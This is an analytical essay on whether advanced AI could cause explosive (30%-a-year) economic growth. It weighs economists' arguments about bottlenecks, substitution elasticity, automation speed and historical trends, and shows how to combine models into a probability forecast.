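The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, doubts that more machines would produce enough of what people want. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might cause congestion. Faster trips would require someone to invent a faster way to travel. He considers growth of 30% very unlikely but does not give a probability.

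Davidson replied that output could rise enormously without new kinds of goods. Gross world product per person is about $10,000, while some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. This calculation probably overstates what is possible, because rich people spend partly on inherently scarce things, such as land in the best locations.

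Benjamin Jones objected that many poor countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that nobody has explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that AI could supply the skilled labour these countries lack. Neither estimated how much of the income gap this would close.

They disagree less about short periods of explosive growth. Benjamin Jones finds such growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, and Davidson agrees that it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. A decade of 30% annual growth would multiply income per person by about 14, and 25 years would multiply it by about 700.

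Part of the dispute is about what to count. Anton Korinek, in his review of Davidson's report, raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems could grow by 30% a year while the human economy does not. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI systems could own property, gross world product might include what they consume.

### When people still do part of the work

Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. They used the same kind of model, but Davidson's figure requires σ = 2/3, while the 50% gain corresponds to a σ of about 0.37.

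Both figures apply if the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would triple with the lower σ and rise eightfold with the higher one. Spread over ten years, these gains would be about 12% and 23% a year, so neither would count as explosive growth.

The gains are much larger when people keep fewer tasks. If people kept 10% of tasks and moved to them freely, output would rise about 2,200-fold with σ = 0.7, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider realistic for consumers' preferences, and 27-fold with σ = 0.3. They support their values of σ partly with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Those estimates run from 0.45 to 0.87, but they should be higher than σ between tasks.

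Preventing explosive growth in this example would require slow automation as well as a low σ, because a 27-fold rise within 12 years would still average more than 30% a year. In his 2026 essay, Charles Jones accepts that growth may accelerate but expects weak links to slow it down.

People might also work less as they became richer. If real wages rose by 10% a year, they would double about every seven years, and many workers could afford to retire early. Output would then grow more slowly than productivity, as long as some essential tasks still needed people.

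### When machines do only research

Davidson found in 2021, as Trammell and Korinek did, that automating research alone would cause explosive growth only if returns to research effort were above 1. That threshold is about three times the US estimate.

Davidson also considers a model in which machines do part of the work in both production and research, with σ equal to 1. In this model, growth would become explosive if capital's share of income rose from about 40% to 75% in both sectors. He gives this result limited weight because such thresholds disappear when σ differs from 1.

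In his later model with Halperin and others, which also sets σ to 1, automating a fifth of hardware research could be enough. The models differ mainly in how they divide up research rather than in what they assume AI can do.

Benjamin Jones thinks the need for experiments would slow research even with AI, because many theories can fit the same facts and researchers need new data to choose between them. If an AI physicist needed a bigger particle collider to test its theory, it would have to wait years for the result. Software research would slow less because its experiments run on computers, though computing power could still be scarce.

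### Scarce inputs, regulation and vested interests

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy that people use. Only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up. So even if resource use rose in proportion to output, the economy could grow about 100-fold before it ran out of sunlight or land. That is enough for 17 years of explosive growth.

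They also try to estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. After farming began, growth accelerated about 30-fold before population became a constraint. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth accelerated another tenfold. They lower the figure after looking at particular inputs, but it remains very uncertain because it rests on only one past case.

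On regulation, they expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, more than nuclear power, which many governments restricted. They point out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, yet the technology spread abroad. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments will let a technology replace their own citizens' jobs.

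Benjamin Jones considers domestic opposition to AI a serious obstacle. Doctors, lawyers and public employees would try to block AI that threatened their work, and owners of older equipment would try to protect its value. Davidson accepts that this could delay growth considerably. But he argues that if one region allowed full automation, it would grow so fast that either others would copy it or it would come to dominate the world economy.

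Even then, world growth would take time to rise. Suppose a region that produces 5% of world output starts growing at 30% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. World growth would start at about 4.4% and take about 19 years to reach 25%.

### How quickly automation would spread

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold total gain from full automation. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is about 12% growth a year. For growth to average at least 30% a year, the transition would have to take 35 years or less.

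They expect full automation to take no more than 30 to 40 years, because computing power and software are both improving quickly. In the highest estimate they consider plausible, full automation requires about ten billion times as much training computation as the first AI with a noticeable effect on the economy. They also argue that most of the growth would come near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Their estimate depends on more computation being enough to automate the hardest tasks. Trammell and Korinek note that new kinds of work could also delay full automation.

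Benjamin Jones adds that firms would have to replace buildings and equipment at an unprecedented pace. The move from horses to aircraft made stables useless and required airports and new skills, and growth of 30% a year would involve a larger change in much less time. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, so explosive growth would be only twice China's peak rate. But China could copy technology that richer countries had developed.

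The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data up to about 2014. Davidson reports that five of the seven tests pointed away from it. The other two suggested that the economy was moving towards it slowly and would reach it around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed it for the rest of the century.

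### How much the distant past matters

Benjamin Jones agrees that growth has accelerated, and gives an argument that doesn't rely on early population figures. US income per person is about 100 times the level at which people would starve. Growth of 2% a year therefore cannot have lasted more than about 230 years, or people at the start would have been too poor to survive.

He rejects the inference that growth could rise tenfold again. Growth has risen tenfold if the early rate was 0.3% a year but a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, and nobody knows the early rate well. In either case, growth has risen by about three percentage points, far less than the rise needed to reach 30%.

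Davidson replied that an economist who reasoned this way in 1600 would have dismissed growth of 3%. This is a good answer to anyone who considers 30% growth impossible, but it does not show that 30% is likely.

He also adjusted Roodman's extrapolation to start from the actual recent growth rate. In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. His model draws at random from these past changes, giving more weight to recent ones. This moves the median date for explosive growth from about 2043 to 2093, with a 15% chance that it never comes. The adjustment does not account for the end of the link between output and population, so even 2093 may be too early for a world without advanced AI.

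Erdil and Besiroglu rely less on the distant past. They use it to support their argument about increasing returns, but their argument about rapid growth in the number of AI workers would hold even if growth had never accelerated before.

### Disputes about parameters and about AI

| Point at issue | Who holds what | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do all work | Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, Trammell and Korinek: growth accelerates in standard models. Benjamin Jones: more machines may not produce more of what people want | How output rises with the number of machines |
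| People keep some tasks | Erdil and Besiroglu: the gains could still be explosive. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones: weak links limit them | σ, and which tasks AI can learn |
| Machines do only research | Davidson in 2021, Trammell and Korinek: this requires returns above 1. Davidson and colleagues in 2026: progress in chips could be enough | Returns to research |
| Scarce inputs and regulation | Erdil and Besiroglu: each is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Benjamin Jones: political resistance would slow it meaningfully | Resources and politics |
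| Speed of automation | Erdil and Besiroglu: 40 years at most. Charles Jones: people will keep some tasks for at least several decades | AI's abilities and how fast firms adopt it |
| Long-run history | Davidson: another large rise is plausible. Benjamin Jones: history supports a rise of only about three points | How to compare growth rates |

Better AI would resolve only some of these disputes. In 2021 Benjamin Jones did not think machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work. Later progress weakens that part of his case, but not his argument that a few bottlenecks could hold back growth even if AI were excellent at everything else. Davidson's estimate would rise from about 30% to about 60% if AI that could replace any remote worker were certain to arrive in time, and his remaining doubt is about economics.

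Data on human workers are a poor guide to the value of abilities that no human has. Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much more a person would produce with a brain ten times as large or ten times as fast, and say that the answer could considerably change their estimate.

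## Combining trends and models in one forecast

Forecasters can combine trends and growth models in three ways, all of which require judgement. They can extend trends in a model's inputs, such as computing power or the share of tasks automated, and use the model to calculate growth. They can start with a probability based on the history of growth and adjust it for evidence about the mechanism. Or they can average the forecasts of several models.

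### Trends as inputs to a model

Cunningham and colleagues use trends as inputs in their model of AI software. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would bring a further gain of about 110-fold, while a twofold yearly gain would bring only 32-fold. The model then determines whether such gains can sustain an acceleration, which requires each point of capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The input trends also depend on one another, so a forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or electricity should lower the trends in both algorithms and computing power.

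Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, combined trends with a model of the whole economy. His model has two inputs:

Y = F(A·K, L)

L is labour, K is information capital such as computers and software, and A is the productivity of that capital. A grows at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Output then becomes proportional to A·K, and the growth rate keeps rising with A (a Type I explosion). If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing.

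In Nordhaus's simulation, A improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extreme after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his definition of a singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. He then checked whether US data up to about 2014 showed the changes the model predicts before a singularity.

| Predicted change | What the data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
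| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Unclear |
| Faster productivity growth | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, down from a peak in the 1950s | No |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising overall, but recently falling for computers | Yes |
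| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, if official statistics miss its gains | No broad rise | No |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and projected that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he also looked for rapidly falling capital prices and faster wage growth in the version published in 2021, and found neither.

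More recent figures lead to similar conclusions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put average US TFP growth over the five years to 2025 at 0.97% a year, almost the same as in Nordhaus's last period. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in private business at 42% in 2023. If it rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus extended, it would reach 80% in about 2104. Jones and Tonetti also found that computers' share of income declined, which does not suggest an approaching takeoff. Nordhaus's trend for information capital ends in 2012, before most of the spending on AI data centres, so that test needs newer data.

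The tests are better at showing that growth has not yet taken off than at predicting when it might. In the simulated economy, raising capital's share from 42% to 80% requires about 5,000 times as much effective capital per worker (A·K/L). A yearly rise of 0.47 percentage points in capital's share implies that effective capital per worker is growing by about 10% a year. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase would take nearly 90 years. If AI raised the growth rate to 50% a year, it would take 21 years.

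### History as a starting probability

Davidson found that history alone gave no reason either to rule out explosive growth or to expect it with confidence, then adjusted this view in the light of growth theory. Bayes' rule gives the size of such an adjustment:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if explosive growth is coming, divided by its probability if it is not. Suppose the chance of explosive growth based on history alone is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Support for a model's assumptions, such as a measurement of the returns to research, counts as evidence, but the model's prediction alone does not, because economists can write models that predict almost anything.

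Sometimes the data hardly change the starting view. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) forecast income per person in 113 countries over the next 50 and 100 years, partly to help economists estimate the costs of climate change. They used data from 1900 to 2017 and filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years. Their model treats each country's income per person as a global level multiplied by the country's position relative to that level. The global level follows the average of the richer countries.

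The forecast depends on how far the global growth rate drifts over decades, and even 118 years of data contain almost no information about this. When Müller and colleagues halved the drift they assumed before using the data, their estimate after using it also halved, from a standard deviation of 1.13 percentage points to 0.56. The table shows the effect on their forecast of growth in world income per person over 100 years.

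| Drift assumed at the start | Median growth per year | 67% range |
|---|---|---|
| Half the main assumption | 2.2% | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| Main assumption | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.0% |
| 1.5 times the main assumption | 2.0% | 0.7% to 3.1% |

The data were more useful for comparing countries. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own record alone, their forecast had South Korea becoming more than six times as rich as the US within a century. Forecasting all the countries together removed such results. When they tested the model using only data up to 1977, it overestimated many countries' positions relative to the global level. Over the next 40 years, 46% of countries fell in the lowest quarter of their forecast range, when only 25% should have. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were more reliable.

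The model has no term for AI, and its data come from a century without explosive growth. Its range is therefore a reasonable starting point that a forecaster still has to adjust for AI.

### Weighting several models

If model 1 gives explosive growth a probability P₁, model 2 gives it P₂, and so on, the combined forecast is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the weight on model i is

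w_i = p_i·D_i / (p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + …)

Here p_i is the weight the forecaster gave model i before looking at the data, and D_i is the probability of the data if model i is true. If all the models fit the past equally well, every D_i is the same and cancels out, so the weights do not change.

The feedback model, in which more people produce more ideas, and the timetable model, in which technology follows a preset path, predict almost the same history. The table shows the final weight on the feedback model if the historical data are 1.2 times or 20 times as probable under it as under the timetable model.

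| Starting weight on the feedback model | Data 1.2 times as probable | Data 20 times as probable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 83% |
| 50% | 55% | 95% |
| 80% | 83% | 99% |

With a ratio of 1.2, the final weight mostly reflects the forecaster's initial opinion. A ratio of 20 would lead most forecasters to agree, but the early population data are too poor to produce one.

Averaging the models' outputs can also mislead. Sixty years after automation, output is 10,000 times its starting level in the feedback model and 37 times in the timetable model. Even if the feedback model has a weight of only 10%, the average is about 1,000 times, which neither model predicts. Averaging the probabilities of particular outcomes, such as growth above 30%, is better.

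Combined forecasts did well for COVID-19 deaths, but forecasters could check those forecasts every week. For AI-driven growth, they have to choose the weights largely by judgement. In the comments on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below 50% on economic arguments alone, and thought recent slow growth should delay the date from Roodman's curve by at least 20 to 40 years. Another reader saw no clear reason to trust Nordhaus's model more than Roodman's, since Nordhaus makes more assumptions about production while Roodman allows for random shocks.

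### Economists' forecasts under rapid AI progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast US growth under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is at least as cheap and reliable. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049.

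| Group | Overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | 80% range with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The rapid scenario hardly affects the economists' overall forecast. If we treat the medians as averages, growth would be about 2.3% in the other scenarios, so a 14% chance of rapid progress adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

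Even in the rapid scenario, economists gave little probability to growth anywhere near 30%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2045–2049, and the 90th percentile was 8.4%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not if AI can do most or all tasks. Both groups are imagining very capable AI, so most of the gap comes from what they think it would do to the economy. The experts in Karger and colleagues' survey also disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI and less about how soon it will arrive.

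The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives some of the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The survey may not represent the profession well. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121, including only two from their list of well-known economists. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference.

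### A worked forecast

Three probabilities are enough for a simple forecast of explosive growth by 2100:

P = a·e + (1 − a)·u

Here a is the probability that AI can do most work by 2080, e is the probability of explosive growth by 2100 if it can, and u is the probability of explosive growth if it cannot. All the values that follow are illustrative assumptions.

Assume that a is 60% and u is 2%. For e, assume that a model with strong feedback gives 75% and a model with weak links gives 5%. With equal weights on the two models, e is 40%, and the forecast is

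P = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 24.8%

Davidson multiplied probabilities in a similar way and arrived at about 30%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central assumption | Assumed range | Forecast across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: AI can do most work by 2080 | 60% | 30% to 90% | 13% to 36% |
| e: explosive growth with such AI | 40% | 5% to 75% | 4% to 46% |
| u: explosive growth without it | 2% | 0% to 5% | 24% to 26% |

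The forecast is most sensitive to e. Raising e by one point adds 0.6 points to the forecast, while raising a by one point adds 0.38. The assumed range for e is also wider, because it covers both the economists' scepticism and the predictions of feedback models. The forecast is 3% when a and e are both at the low end of their ranges and 68% when both are at the high end.

Better forecasts of when AI will arrive matter little to someone who expects it to have a small effect on growth. If annual growth would be 5% with AI and 2% without it, raising the probability that AI arrives from 30% to 90% increases the growth forecast only from 2.9% to 4.7%.

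The value of e in turn depends on the weights given to the two models. A 20% weight on the feedback model lowers the forecast to 12%, and an 80% weight raises it to 37%. Historical data barely change these weights, so the forecasts of two people who agree on all the evidence could still differ by 25 points. The value of e must also be averaged over arrival dates, because AI that arrives in 2079 leaves much less time for growth to accelerate than AI that arrives in 2035.

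### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who combines a trend with a model can easily count the same history twice. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20% probability of explosive growth, and the long acceleration of growth is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. The forecaster then finds that a model of ideas and population fits the acceleration well, and triples the odds again to 9:4, or 69%, despite having learned no new fact about the economy. To justify the second increase, the model would need support from other evidence, such as Kremer's comparison of isolated regions.

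Counting the same evidence twice can also make a forecast too low. Economists in the survey cited both the historical growth rate and the slow spread of earlier technologies. These arguments overlap, because slow spread is one reason growth stayed steady. Suppose the steady record is a third as likely if explosive growth is coming as it is otherwise. Counting that evidence once lowers a 20% probability of explosive growth to about 8%, and counting it twice lowers the probability to about 3%.

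Double counting also makes forecast ranges too narrow. If two forecasts have the same standard deviation s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

s·√((1 + ρ)/2)

Suppose a trend forecast and a model forecast each have an error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, averaging the two forecasts reduces the standard deviation to 0.71 points. But if the forecaster used the same trend to set the model's parameters, the correlation between the errors might be 0.9, and averaging would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.97. Someone who assumed independence would then report a range more than a quarter too narrow. Adding more forecasts based on the same record would hardly help, because with that correlation between every pair of errors, averaging even an unlimited number of forecasts would leave a standard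 deviation of 0.95.
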